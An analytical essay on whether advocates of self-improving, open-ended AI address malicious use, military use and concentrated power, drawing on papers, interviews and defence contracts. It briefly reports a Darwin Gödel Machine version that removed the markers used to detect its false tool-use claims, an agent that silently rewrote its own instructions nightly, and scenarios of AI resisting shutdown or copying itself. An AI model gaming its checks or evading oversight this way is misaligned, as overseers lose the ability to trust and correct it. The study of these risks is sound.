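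*Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Clune, describes a program in which one AI agent keeps writing and testing new ones. Hu, Lu and Clune warn that code written by a language model could do damage through incompetence or poor alignment, and they recommend running it in a sandbox. They think overtly malicious code is very unlikely with the models they used. They argue for publishing because the method is easy to program and needs no expensive hardware, so people ought to know about it and prepare for the risks. The paper doesn't discuss malicious users, who would benefit from the same ease of programming and modest hardware needs.

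The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a coding agent that edits its own code. It warns that the agent could become harder to understand with each change and could amplify bad behaviour that its tests fail to catch. The researchers ran it in a sandbox with time limits and kept a record of every version. When they tried to train the system not to claim that it had used tools when it hadn't, one version cheated by removing the markers they relied on to detect such false claims. Here again, the program misbehaved without anyone using it maliciously.

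### What a run costs

The price of a run helps to determine how many people could misuse a system, and some of these systems are cheap to run. Sachs (2026) reports in *AI researchers are coming* that the 2024 version of The AI Scientist could produce a paper for as little as $15. Clune put the cost of the paper that later passed peer review at around $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, and the system finished it within 15 hours. A run of *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* cost a few hundred dollars. The Darwin Gödel Machine cost far more, at roughly $22,000 for a run of about two weeks on a standard programming benchmark. A criminal gang could afford even that, and almost anyone with a credit card could afford the other amounts.

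These prices, however, are for research on machine learning, where an experiment is a program and a computer can check the result. They don't include the cost of training the language models, which the researchers rented from companies that can refuse a request or close an account. They also don't account for failures. Only one of the three papers the team submitted scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and none met the standard of the main conference. A hostile user would have to pay for many failed attempts and recognise the one that worked.

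Anyone who wants a longer list of publications can already afford to have The AI Scientist write papers and send them to conferences under a human name. Yanan Sui, a workshop chair for a large machine-learning conference, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would probably make the pressure on peer review "much worse", and some conferences have begun to set limits. Its developers had warned in 2024 that automatic submissions could overwhelm reviewers, and said that papers written mostly by AI should be labelled as such. That warning names an act, ties it to a property of the system and proposes a remedy, so it passes three tests and counts as specific. The advocates know academic publishing well and could see how this abuse would work, which may explain why their most specific warning about misuse concerns academic spam.

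### Starting from the attacker

The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains how AI could be misused in crime and conflict, as *The AI Scientist* does for peer review. It covers digital threats, such as automated hacking and fraudulent emails tailored to each victim; physical threats, such as attacks with drones and other robots; and political threats, such as mass surveillance, propaganda and faked video. For each group, it examines what attackers lack the time, money or skill to do, and how AI might change that. For instance, writing a convincing fraudulent email used to require someone to study the victim. If a program can do that, a fraudster can send convincing emails to many people.

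The advocates' examples include digital threats (malware) and physical ones (viruses and poisons). Their research papers give no political example, although a propagandist could obviously use a search that keeps producing new messages and builds on whichever ones work best. The 2018 report names actors, acts and remedies, but nothing in it depends on how the AI is built. A specific warning about AI-GAs would need to combine the report's account of attackers with the advocates' knowledge of the method.

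Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) had a good opportunity to combine them in *Position*. They research AI and security in Germany and aren't advocates of the method, though they thank Lehman for discussing the paper with them. They argue that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They list seven kinds of risk, from unpredictability to harm to society, but don't include malicious use. They build on Hughes and colleagues but cite neither Urbina's experiment nor the 2018 report.

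They do offer a sharper account of why open-ended search might produce something dangerous. They imagine a system that makes one scientific discovery after another. Most are harmless, but one makes it possible to create a dangerous biological agent, and nobody watching the early discoveries could have told which later one it would be. They write the estimated risk of a discovery A as:

R(A) = E[h(A) | M]

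Here h(A) is the harm associated with the discovery, M is everything an observer has learned from earlier discoveries, and E is the average over chance. The observer accepts a discovery if R(A) stays below some threshold. An open-ended system must keep producing things that are harder to foresee, so a series of acceptable discoveries does not guarantee that the next will be acceptable.

The formula attaches harm to a discovery regardless of who has it. Under it, a poison recipe is as harmful in a locked drawer as in a murderer's hands. To cover malicious use, h would have to depend on who has the discovery as well as on what it is. A developer could then reduce the risk by controlling who sees the results, without changing the search.

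Some of the remedies that Sheth and colleagues propose could help a malicious user. They suggest running a second open-ended system that searches specifically for new harmful results, so that overseers can tell when the main system is getting close to one. This is much like what Urbina and colleagues did, and a malicious user would have reason to steal the output. They also suggest building an environment that leads a system to produce unsafe results, in order to expose its weaknesses. Both ideas may be worthwhile, but they require secrecy, which the paper doesn't discuss.

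*Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which Rocktäschel co-wrote, already uses open-ended search to generate a wide variety of prompts that get a language model to misbehave. Sheth and colleagues cite it when they list testing other AI systems as a benefit of open-ended methods. A developer can use the prompts to fix the model, but anyone else could use them to get around its safeguards. Of the projects discussed here, this one brings an open-ended method closest to a working means of attack, and it needs no robot laboratory or runaway process.

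The position paper describes a harmful act and how it would work, but it names no hostile actor and gives no likelihood. Its technical remedies depend on an operator who wants to apply them. It also calls for governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, which would bind a reluctant company but not a criminal who avoids being audited. As a warning about misuse, it is partly complete, like the paper by Ecoffet and colleagues six years earlier.

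### Biology and software in 2026

Much of the recent concern about misuse in biology is about models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences and structures. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that a model that can design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus better at infecting cells. These models replace some laboratory trial and error with predictions, which are improving. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how large the *uplift* is, meaning how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than without it. The concern comes from what the models have learned about biology and doesn't depend on open-ended search.

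There may be a connection, though, because a search can run by itself only if there is a quick way to evaluate its results, such as POET's simulator or Urbina's toxicity predictions. In most of biology, evaluating a result has required a slow and expensive experiment, which is one reason The AI Scientist runs its experiments only on a computer. Better predictive models could remove that obstacle for drug companies and attackers alike, if their predictions are accurate enough to trust.

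Computers can already test software quickly by running it, so if open-ended methods help attackers in the near future, it will probably be in software. The evidence so far is indirect. The break-in by OpenAI's agent in July 2026 involved no criminal. Sheth and colleagues describe security weaknesses in the online collections from which users of AI agents download skills. They also describe skills for one popular agent, OpenClaw, that let it rewrite its own instructions and memory without asking the user. One such agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that kept adding to its instructions, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

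Sheth and colleagues present these cases as early signs of an AI drifting away from what its owner wants, and they regard the agents as forerunners of open-ended AI, not full examples of it. But the same two weeks would also help a criminal who had slipped a malicious skill into one of those collections, because the owner of an agent that constantly rewrites itself has little reason to suspect one more change.

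## Do advocates name these risks when they speak about AI in general?

Clune has named these risks, most clearly in an article he signed with 24 other people. The article covers malicious use, automated warfare and concentrated power, but it is about AI in general and doesn't mention AI-generating algorithms. When he speaks for himself about the dangers of AI, he usually describes harmful things an AI system might do and seldom says who might be directing it.

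### The article in *Science*

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that AI might outperform people in many important fields within this decade or the next. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of modern neural networks, and their co-authors include computer scientists, several legal scholars and a historian. The article appeared in the journal *Science* the day before a government summit on AI safety in Seoul.

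The authors name all three risks. They write that advanced AI could "enable large-scale criminal or terrorist activities". "In the hands of a few powerful actors", it could also worsen global inequality or make automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance easier. In a later list of research problems, they say some people will "inevitably" misuse AI or act recklessly with it. They want tools that can detect and defend against large influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks.

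This warning about malicious use passes three of the five tests. Bengio and colleagues name kinds of people (criminals and terrorists), describe harmful acts, and propose remedies that range from defensive tools to outside audits of what a model can do. They don't say how likely a serious attack is, since "inevitably" covers misuse of any size, including cheating in an exam. They also don't connect the danger to any way of building AI. The warning counts as specific because it passes most of the tests, but it fails the one that matters most here. It would apply just as well to a general AI assembled by hand, so it teaches readers nothing about AI-GAs, though that isn't a fault in an article on AI policy.

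Bengio and colleagues warn about warfare and later name the militaries that might bring it about. They also explain why an army might hand decisions to AI despite having doubts. If AI becomes faster and cheaper than people, an army that pays people to check its every decision risks losing to one that doesn't. Companies and governments face the same pressure. This explanation rests on competition, so it would apply to any fast, cheap AI. Bengio and colleagues complain that existing guidelines often leave out military systems, but they propose no rule specifically for armies.

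They say least about concentrated power. The "few powerful actors" could be companies, governments or rich individuals, and the article doesn't explain how they would gain or keep control over everyone else. They note that technology companies have enough cash to pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones. They use this to show how much further AI can advance, though it also bears on who will own the most powerful AI. The warning about concentrated power names a harm but passes none of the other tests, so it is generic.

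### Bad goals, given on purpose or by accident

The article's discussion of risk is mostly about autonomous AI, systems that pursue goals and act in the world by themselves. One sentence applies directly to AI-GAs: "Malicious actors could deliberately embed undesirable goals." In 2019 Clune had worried that a researcher might unintentionally produce a violent or deceitful AI, and five years later he put his name to this warning that someone might do so on purpose.

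Bengio and colleagues don't explain how anyone would do it. They turn to well-meaning developers, whose systems can go wrong in two ways. The reward used in training usually doesn't capture everything the developers want, so the AI may pursue the reward as literally written. The training data also never covers every situation, so the AI may pursue the wrong goal in a new one. A malicious developer would face the same problems. Someone who tried to train an AI to attack one country's power grid might end up with an AI that attacked power grids in general, including the developer's own.

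The rest of the article applies whether the AI got its bad goal by malice or by accident. In either case, people may be unable to stop it. It might win their trust, acquire money, copy itself across the world's servers and, in open conflict, deploy weapons, "including biological ones". The passage is about loss of control, although a reader skimming for military dangers could easily mistake it for a warning about armies.

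It makes sense to treat the cases together, because a malicious person could start something that nobody, including that person, can stop. But a more obedient AI would help both a terrorist group and a careful laboratory. The authors seem to recognise this, because they call for governments to enforce standards against both recklessness and misuse rather than relying on better engineering alone.

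### What a signature shows

Clune agreed with the article enough to sign it as an author, but his signature doesn't show that he wrote or asked for the sentence about terrorists, or how much that danger worries him. He is the twelfth author listed, and the group describes the article as a "short consensus paper", so each author probably accepted some wording that they would not have chosen. The article's omissions are even weaker evidence of his views. He may have wanted a passage on open-ended search and failed to persuade the others, or he may never have suggested one.

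*World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the article, quotes several of its authors separately, including Clune. He says people must prepare for risks that may sound like science fiction, such as AI systems that hack into essential infrastructure, large-scale political manipulation, "AI robot soldiers and fully autonomous killer drones", and AIs that try to stop people from turning them off. He describes weapons more vividly than the article does. But he doesn't say who would send the drones or whom the manipulation would serve, and he describes the hacking as something AI systems do. His list is generic because it passes only the test for harmful acts.

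In a separate quotation about his own field, he says that AI is already speeding up AI development and that a breakthrough in how to create a rapidly self-improving system "could happen any month". He adds that the odds rise as AI improves and as investment in it grows.

Together, the two quotations provide much of the basis for a specific warning about self-improving AI, that whoever made the breakthrough could then have the hackers and the drones as well. Clune doesn't connect them. He asks what would happen after the breakthrough, but not who would own the system.

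Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer who also signed the article, had about as much space as Clune in the same press release, but he used it to describe a danger that people would cause. He thinks one of the biggest immediate risks is that government and industry learn to process data fast enough to control society, which could end in a totalitarian state.

### The statement on extinction

A year earlier, Clune had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center published it on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Its signatories want reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

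The sentence doesn't mention misuse or specify what would cause the extinction. It could cover a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, a war between armies of machines, or an AI that nobody could switch off. The comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics don't clarify whether misuse is included, since governments wage nuclear war on purpose, while a pandemic can start without a culprit.

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, then said that industry and governments "also" needed to confront the possibility that future AIs could threaten human existence. The statement itself does not make this distinction. Hendrycks apparently saw misuse as mostly separate from the problem in the statement, although his remark does not rule out a catastrophe that somebody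 causes deliberately.

Adrien Ecoffet, Clune's co-author on the 2020 safety paper, also signed. Stanley, Lehman and Rocktäschel are not among the several hundred signatories the Center for AI Safety's page shows before the reader clicks for more. Even if they did not sign, that would be weak evidence about their views on misuse, because someone could refuse to sign because extinction seemed far-fetched and still worry a great deal about criminals using AI.

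### In conversation

Advocates have more room in interviews, and Clune has given several long ones. In December 2022 he discussed AI-GAs on the TWIML AI podcast. The episode page, *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune* (2022), mentions "inherent safety issues with these learning algorithms". The word "inherent" places the danger in the algorithms, as Clune's 2019 paper does, but a one-line summary is weak evidence of what he and the host said.

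His March 2023 appearance on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, is better evidence. He repeated his estimate from three months earlier of a 30 percent chance of general AI by 2030. He defined general AI as AI that does half of the work people were paid for in 2023. He said progress was so fast that society needed to think deeply about whether to build such systems, how fast to build them and how to do so safely.

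At the end of the interview he proposed that everyone in his field take something like doctors' "Hippocratic oath" to do no harm. He also asked researchers to be humble about "unknown unknowns" and to take responsibility for what they build. He didn't mention malicious users, weapons or concentrated power.

As a warning about misuse, Clune's advice passes only the test of offering a remedy, and that remedy, an oath, suits carelessness better than malice. An oath can influence people who want to behave well but haven't thought enough about the consequences of their work. It has little effect on anyone else, which is why medicine also has licences and criminal law. Crime is also a known risk rather than an unknown unknown.

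Clune came closer to the subject in another part of the interview. To explain open-ended search, he pointed to natural evolution, which never stops innovating, and gave COVID as one example of its recent output. He wanted to find the ingredients that would let a computer program do the same. Later he said that an AI able to cure cancer would probably have to become a scientist and learn which experiments to run. Such an AI might also help somebody create a new disease. Clune didn't make that connection, but people improvise in interviews, so the omission doesn't show that he had never thought of it.

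In January 2025 he spoke for about two hours on another podcast. According to the summary of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jeff Clune* (2025), he called for safety measures, particularly as AI becomes powerful and open-ended. The summary gives two examples of what could go wrong: agents that do harm inadvertently and malicious actors who use AI destructively. According to the summary, he also supported democratic coalitions and regulation.

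If the summary is accurate, Clune mentioned malicious people while discussing the future of open-ended AI, which he hadn't done in 2019. But the wording is the programme's. The summary doesn't identify the malicious actors or what they would destroy, or explain why open-endedness would help them. It passes none of the tests except the one on remedies.

There is less evidence on other advocates. Stanley debated Liron Shapira on the programme *Doom Debates*, and a listener reviewed the debate in *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates*. The listener wondered whether an open-ended superintelligence, which has no fixed goal, would still avoid being turned off, or would gather resources so that it could keep exploring. These questions are the listener's own and concern control, so they don't show what Stanley thinks about misuse. For Lehman and Rocktäschel, the best guide is still the research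 papers they helped to write.

### Clune's reasons for building it anyway

Clune returned to the subject after co-founding Recursive. He says many people ask him why, given the risks, he works on AI-GAs, which he now also calls self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* (2026), he answers that he has thought about the question for more than a decade and has lost sleep over it. He sees "tremendous risks" in superintelligence, and he says open-ended algorithms carry unique risks because they are creative, can surprise people and never stop making discoveries.

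The essay doesn't mention malicious users, weapons or concentrated power. Clune comes closest to discussing power when he says that society will need to "completely rethink resource allocation" so that the least well-off benefit from AI. That concern is about poverty, since a government or company could share the wealth generously and still keep all the control.

He gives three reasons for going ahead. One is that he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He says superintelligence could cure all diseases, end shortages without further damage to the planet, give everyone a nearly free personal education and let people explore the stars. He describes the risks much more briefly, which makes his comparison hard to check. A reader can't tell whether he weighed the cures against only the danger of a runaway AI, or also against what a hostile state might do with an AI that understood disease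 well enough to cure all of it.

Clune also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, and concludes that people who care about safety should be among the builders. This is a reasonable answer to the danger of accidents, since a careful team is less likely to have one, but a weaker answer to misuse. If the technology is inevitable, a careful team doesn't prevent a hostile one from building its own version later, and someone could steal or abuse even a well-made system. To prevent misuse, the careful team would have to keep the technology away from hostile people or give everyone else a defence in time. Clune doesn't discuss either possibility in the essay.

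His remaining reason is that open-ended methods can make AI safer. He cites *Rainbow Teaming* and two projects of his own, *Automated Capability Discovery* and *Foundation Model Self-Play*, as methods that automatically find surprising abilities and weaknesses in leading models. Developers can then fix the weaknesses. He doesn't mention that attackers could use the same findings.

Clune does cite the *Science* article, which mentions terrorists, and he may have thought that enough for a short personal essay. But the essay, unlike the 2019 paper, isn't limited to issues unique to AI-GAs. He set out to explain why he builds this technology "despite the risks", and misuse is one of the risks he had warned governments about two years earlier.

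### Exceptions to the pattern

The *Science* article and the 2026 essay fit a pattern in which advocates mention misuse when they discuss AI in general and focus on surprise and control when they discuss their own method. Other texts don't fit it. The extinction statement and Clune's closing remarks on TalkRL are about AI in general but don't mention misuse. The 2024 paper on The AI Scientist mentions misuse, although it is about one particular system.

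Whether a text names these risks may depend more on who wrote it than on its subject. Criminals, terrorists and malicious actors appear in an article with 25 authors and in a podcast's summary of its guest. Where the words are certainly Clune's alone, he describes what AI systems might do or leaves the risks unnamed. The texts are few and nearly all involve one man, so this pattern could easily be chance. But it fits his long-standing belief that an AI-GA may surprise whoever builds it.

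A researcher with the opposite belief wrote quite directly about misuse in an essay reprinted in Scientific American as *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI*. The researcher evolves simulated creatures and their brains, and hopes eventually to reach human-level intelligence. This method is similar to what Clune proposes, though it isn't quite open-ended search because the creatures that perform best at set tasks get to reproduce.

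The essayist is "not very concerned" about unintended consequences. The essayist argues that each generation of creatures gets better at handling the errors of earlier ones, so evolution should expose and remove most problems in simulation, before they can do damage in the real world. Clune would probably object that a search can also reward creatures for hiding a problem. The essayist does concede that evolving AI this way "doesn't prevent misuse".

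The concession passes none of the five tests because the essayist names no misuser and no act. The essayist is more specific about power, arguing that automation makes the owners of machines richer and everyone else poorer, and that without a better way to distribute wealth, AI workers could end up serving the very few people who own them. This is an intermediate warning because it identifies a group and a harm, though it would apply to any machine that replaces workers.

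The essayist also declines to say more about misuse on the grounds that it is "a moral question, not a scientific one" and that a scientist's duty is to report what the experiments show. Many researchers may feel the same way, which would help explain why technical papers contain so little about criminals. But moral and scientific questions are hard to separate in this kind of work. The same essay suggests evolving trustworthy machines by favoring those that show kindness, honesty and empathy, and choosing which traits to reward is a moral decision.

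## What have advocates said about weapons and military use?

Advocates have said even less about military use than about criminal use. Clune's 2019 paper doesn't discuss weapons, and Ecoffet and colleagues mention biological and nuclear weapons only as discoveries that a society of scientists who share freely might regret. In the papers, interviews and essays described above, no advocate asks what an army might do with an AI-GA. The Pentagon has nevertheless funded some of Clune's research, and a company that helped build The AI Scientist has made defence one of its main businesses.

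Clune's most direct statement on weapons is still the 2024 press quotation about robot soldiers and killer drones, in which he proposes no rule for them. He usually doesn't say who would cause the harm, but he can be more direct about criminals. His curriculum vitae lists a 2023 article for the Canadian magazine Maclean's, with a subtitle about how digital trickery will help fraudsters deceive people "on an entirely new scale". It lists no similar article about weapons.

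The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, gave AI researchers two prominent opportunities to oppose autonomous weapons publicly. Its 2015 open letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Signers of its 2018 pledge promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. We would learn more about an advocate from a signature on the pledge, because signers made a promise about their own work. Clune's CV mentions neither document, but academics seldom list petitions there, so this isn't evidence that he declined to sign. The statements by Stanley, Lehman and Rocktäschel described above don't show whether they signed either document.

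### Research money from the Pentagon

Clune's CV lists two grants from DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research. In 2012 he co-wrote the proposal for "Matter Compiler", a project on visual tools for exploring manufacturing designs, which received $824,000. In 2018 he led a project with Nick Cheney that received $1,669,969 from DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, the largest published amount of any grant on his list.

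The 2018 project addressed catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns a new task. Clune and Cheney proposed controlling which parts of a network can change at any moment, so that new learning doesn't overwrite old learning. This is close to the second pillar of an AI-GA, learning the learning algorithm. Delivery robots and armed robots could both use such a method to learn on the job.

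A defence agency had paid for closely related research a year before Clune published the safety section of his 2019 paper. This makes it less likely that he left military use out of the paper because he didn't know armed forces were interested in the field. The grant doesn't show that he wanted to build weapons, or that the armed forces used the results.

### Sakana AI and the Japanese armed forces

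The Tokyo company Sakana AI worked with Clune on The AI Scientist and counts the Darwin Gödel Machine among its projects. Clune's CV lists no position at Sakana AI, so the company's contracts aren't evidence of his views.

Sakana AI entered the defence sector in March 2025, when it won one of three awards at a 60-company competition run by the US and Japanese defence ministries. It proposed forecasting disease outbreaks with a model of how people move, and detecting AI-generated images in disinformation. That May its chief executive, David Ha, argued that Japan should be able to build its own defence AI. The Japan Times (2025) reported his concern that, as American policy turned inward, AI services could become "a bargaining chip for countries".

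In November 2025 Motoki Sato, who now helps to run the company's defence subsidiary, told a symposium of Japan's defence procurement agency how the company's research might help. His presentation, *防衛分野における最先端AIの活用* ("Using cutting-edge AI in defence") (Sato, 2025), described The AI Scientist as an example of open-ended search because it tries something, scores its own work, revises it and tries again. He suggested that the same loop could direct drones. A program would decide what needed doing, set priorities, send orders to each aircraft, analyse what the drones found and write a report. It could also search social media on behalf of intelligence analysts, score what it found and draw conclusions.

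Sato also presented a way to control a single drone. The user writes a mission in ordinary language, and a general-purpose AI model uses the camera images to issue simple commands, such as moving forward or taking a picture. In the demonstration, the drone's mission was to find a tank, observe it from as close as possible, circle in search of others, and land. Sato argued that training a separate AI for every task and type of drone takes too much computing power and expertise, and that developers have to start again when conditions change.

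These slides connect open-ended search to military use more directly than anything the advocates have written, but they use the term loosely. A drone that finds the tanks and lands has finished its job, so it isn't open-ended in the sense that Hughes and colleagues proposed. Its abilities also come from a model pretrained on general knowledge, not from a growing population of agents like POET's walkers. The demonstration was a reconnaissance mission, and the drone didn't attack anything.

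The Japan News' *Japan Defense Agency to Develop AI Intelligence Analysis System* (March 2026) reported that the procurement agency would commission research from Sakana AI through fiscal 2027, aiming eventually to equip Japan's army with the system. When soldiers photograph enemy forces with phones or drones, the AI would identify the location and equipment and send the details to headquarters as text. It would combine reports from different units on a map and could propose where commanders should deploy their forces. According to Australian Defence Magazine, the research covers images, sound and other data from land, sea and air.

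Mynavi News' *Sakana AI、防衛を主軸事業の一つに 専門子会社設立、防衛省との研究実績も* (2026) reported that the defence ministry placed another order in August 2026, for AI to help intelligence analysts gather and manage information. In November the company set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense. Jiji Press' *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* says the subsidiary will seek orders for military command systems and drones, and that separating it from the parent company should help protect classified information. None of these reports says that the systems will use open-ended search.

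### How an AI arms race could lead to war

The advocates' texts don't explain how military AI could cause a catastrophe, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) does so in detail. It begins with lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, target and kill people without human intervention. Leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die and the public will turn against them. Sending machines removes much of that deterrent. Remote-controlled drones also keep soldiers out of danger, but they need human operators and an enemy can jam their signals. Autonomous weapons have neither limit, so a country could use far more of them. The argument that machines make leaders less hesitant to start wars seems strongest when a powerful country attacks a weak one. An equally strong opponent could retaliate against the attacker's cities,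 so the attacker's public would still have reason to object.

The second danger is speed. Competition pushes armies to automate, as the *Science* article also argued. As each side automates more, the fighting gets faster and harder for people to keep up with, which gives both sides a reason to automate further. Hendrycks and colleagues think people might eventually have to give up control because they could no longer follow what was happening.

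US forces use the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The US military says the system has cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes, according to Jiji Press' *Япония рассматривает отечественный ИИ для системы командования Сил самообороны* (2026). The same report describes Japan's plan to put AI into its command and control system for the first time, with Sakana AI's technology among the candidates. Japan's defence ministry worries that its forces could make decisions more slowly and less accurately than an opponent's. Foreign progress has thus given Japan a reason to speed up, although people still make the decisions in the system it is considering.

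Speed is most dangerous if machines can also retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. If two countries had automated their defences, a mistake could trigger attacks and counterattacks before anyone could intervene. They call this a *flash war*. The market soon recovered in 2010, but the deaths in a flash war would be permanent.

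They also give an example of a person preventing such a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on. He was right, and a machine that followed the protocol might have started a nuclear war. The example doesn't show that people are always safer, since another officer might have believed the alarm.

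Cyberattacks add the problem of identifying the attacker. AI could help a state hide its part in an attack on a power grid, for example. The state would then have less reason to fear retaliation, and the victim might retaliate against an innocent country.

Competition can also make leaders accept risks they would otherwise refuse. In an example with illustrative percentages, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who expect a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they make them more autonomous, but a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. The leaders might take the 10 percent risk even if it endangered everyone. If two rival countries each took such a risk independently, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 percent. Decisions that each side considers reasonable can therefore put both in greater danger. Hendrycks and colleagues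 want safety regulation and international coordination to reduce this pressure.

### What an AI-GA might add

These dangers don't depend on how anyone builds the AI. An autonomous weapon reduces the risk to its owner's soldiers whether engineers designed it by hand or a search produced it. But some properties of AI-GAs could make other parts of the problem worse. The advocates don't make this argument, so what follows is inference from their descriptions of the method.

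Hendrycks and colleagues point out that new military technology makes it harder for countries to judge who is stronger, and a government that overestimates its strength may start a war it can't win. The sudden jump that Clune described in 2019, which needs no extra computing power, would add to the uncertainty. Spies can count a rival's warships and perhaps estimate the size of its data centres, but neither would reveal such a jump. A government that feared a rival was about to make one might attack before it happened. But it might also get some warning of the jump, as Clune expected, or decide that a method with few results so far was no threat.

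Training agents through competition could make a flash war more likely. Ecoffet and colleagues describe Tierra, a simulated world of programs that copy themselves in shared computer memory. Its designer wrote the first program by hand, and evolution then produced parasites that exploited other programs, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. Nobody had rewarded the programs for attacking one another. A military search would probably reward attacks directly, and its agents would practise against opponents from their own simulation. When such an agent first met a foreign system, neither side would know how the two would react, much as with the trading programs in 2010.

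Ordinary training can also produce unfamiliar tactics. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, using manoeuvres that the pilot couldn't match. An AI-GA that kept generating new opponents and conditions might find many more such tactics. It is unknown how many would work outside the simulator, since an agent can exploit errors in the simulation.

An AI-GA could also make it harder to hold commanders responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officers will blame war crimes on faults in their automated systems. That excuse would be more convincing if no engineer had chosen the system's behaviour and nobody could explain it. But ordinary neural networks may already be opaque enough for officers to use this excuse.

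### Would an army want one?

An army may refuse to use such agents because it needs weapons that behave as its officers expect. Ecoffet and colleagues give it good reasons to refuse. They write that the products of an open-ended search may be too far removed from its starting conditions for anyone to predict. They also suggest that researchers might want agents to go beyond the aims that drove the search, as people do when they use birth control or pursue art, but a commander is unlikely to want this in a weapon. Finally, they ask whether an evolved agent would mind being turned off, which would worry anyone who had to cancel an attack.

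Japan's plans for drones to fly alongside its next fighter aircraft illustrate both sides of the argument. In *ＡＩ技術の適用方法の具体化に関する研究に係る説明書* (2026), a call for research proposals, Japan's Ministry of Defense asks for a drone that can explain the basis of its decisions to the pilot. An agent that nobody understands would have trouble meeting that requirement. But the ministry also wants the drone to assess its surroundings and act appropriately on many kinds of mission when it stops receiving instructions. That favours an agent that can cope with situations its designers didn't foresee, which is one of the abilities Clune hopes AI-GAs will produce.

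An army could meet both requirements by keeping the agents in the laboratory. It could run a search for new tactics, have officers examine the results, and teach the useful ones to pilots or program them into conventional weapons. Commanders could still predict how their own forces would behave, while the enemy would face something new. The need for predictability is therefore a better argument against evolved weapons than against evolved plans. An army might accept even evolved weapons if it expected to lose without them.

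### The limits developers set

Some AI companies have set limits on military use. In early 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, said its contracts with the US defence department should exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sakana AI says in its own defence policy that the dispute over these limits is unresolved, with arguments continuing over contracts and in court. Sakana AI also excludes both uses, and says it relies on technical design and contract terms to keep its products from using lethal force autonomously.

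Sakana AI trusts Japanese law, which restricts the armed forces to self-defence and controls arms exports, to set other limits. As an example of this restraint, the company says Japanese forces have protected the equipment of US and other allied forces every year since 2017 without using weapons in a way that harmed anyone. That record is reassuring about guard duty in peacetime, but it is weaker evidence of how the restrictions would hold up in a war.

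Excluding autonomous weapons also leaves much of the danger from speed in place. A system can identify enemy equipment and propose where to send troops while leaving the decision to a commander. But a commander who has only minutes, and who believes the enemy is moving just as fast, may have little choice but to accept the proposal. Both exclusions also allow an army to use open-ended search to invent new tactics in simulation, since that involves neither surveillance of its own citizens nor an attack on anyone.

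## Would enough computing power give the first builder a lasting advantage?

Computing power would probably give the first builder a lasting lead only if AI sped up AI research enough to outweigh its growing difficulty, and if rivals couldn't copy the result. Estimates from 2026 suggest that the speed-up isn't large enough yet, but a plausible change to one number would reverse that finding. Even a short lead could do lasting damage if the people who held it used it to seize a government.

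A first-mover advantage is the benefit of building a technology before rivals do, whether or not the benefit lasts. No advocate has argued in print that an AI-GA would create one, but Clune's 2019 paper contains most of the premises for that argument.

### An argument Clune didn't make

What follows is a reconstruction. The premises are Clune's, but he doesn't put them together or draw the conclusion.

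According to Clune, an AI-GA can use all the computing power its builder has. A team on the manual path gains less from extra processors because it still has to work out which components to combine. Clune accepts that the manual path uses computation more efficiently, so it has the advantage when computing power is scarce. As computing power grows, the advantage shifts towards AI-GAs, and presumably towards whoever can run the largest one.

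Next comes the sudden jump to general AI that Clune thought possible. Rivals would have no reason to hurry until it had happened.

Clune expects general AI to speed up science, including "further advances in AI itself". The first builder could use its AI to develop a better one while everyone else was still doing research at human speed, and if that work went well, its lead would grow.

The outer-loop search uses far more computing power than the learner it produces, so a builder whose search succeeds will have much more than it needs to run that learner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search running on 100,000 processors produces a mind that needs only 100. The builder could immediately run a thousand copies and set them all to AI research. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group hosted by Katja Grace (2014), a commenter made the general point that when a new AI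 technology arrives, the world often already has many times the hardware needed to run it.

But the first builder could lose this advantage to theft, because running the finished AI takes far less computing power than repeating the search that produced it. Someone who stole the AI would need 100 processors instead of the 100,000 needed for the search.

Clune's remark that small teams can start work right away also counts against the reconstruction, though less than it seems to, because he means work on the algorithms. A small team might find the missing ingredient on modest computers but be unable to run the search at full size. It could rent the machines it needs. It could also sell the idea to a company that has them, which would help the richest builder most, or publish it, which would help every builder with enough computers.

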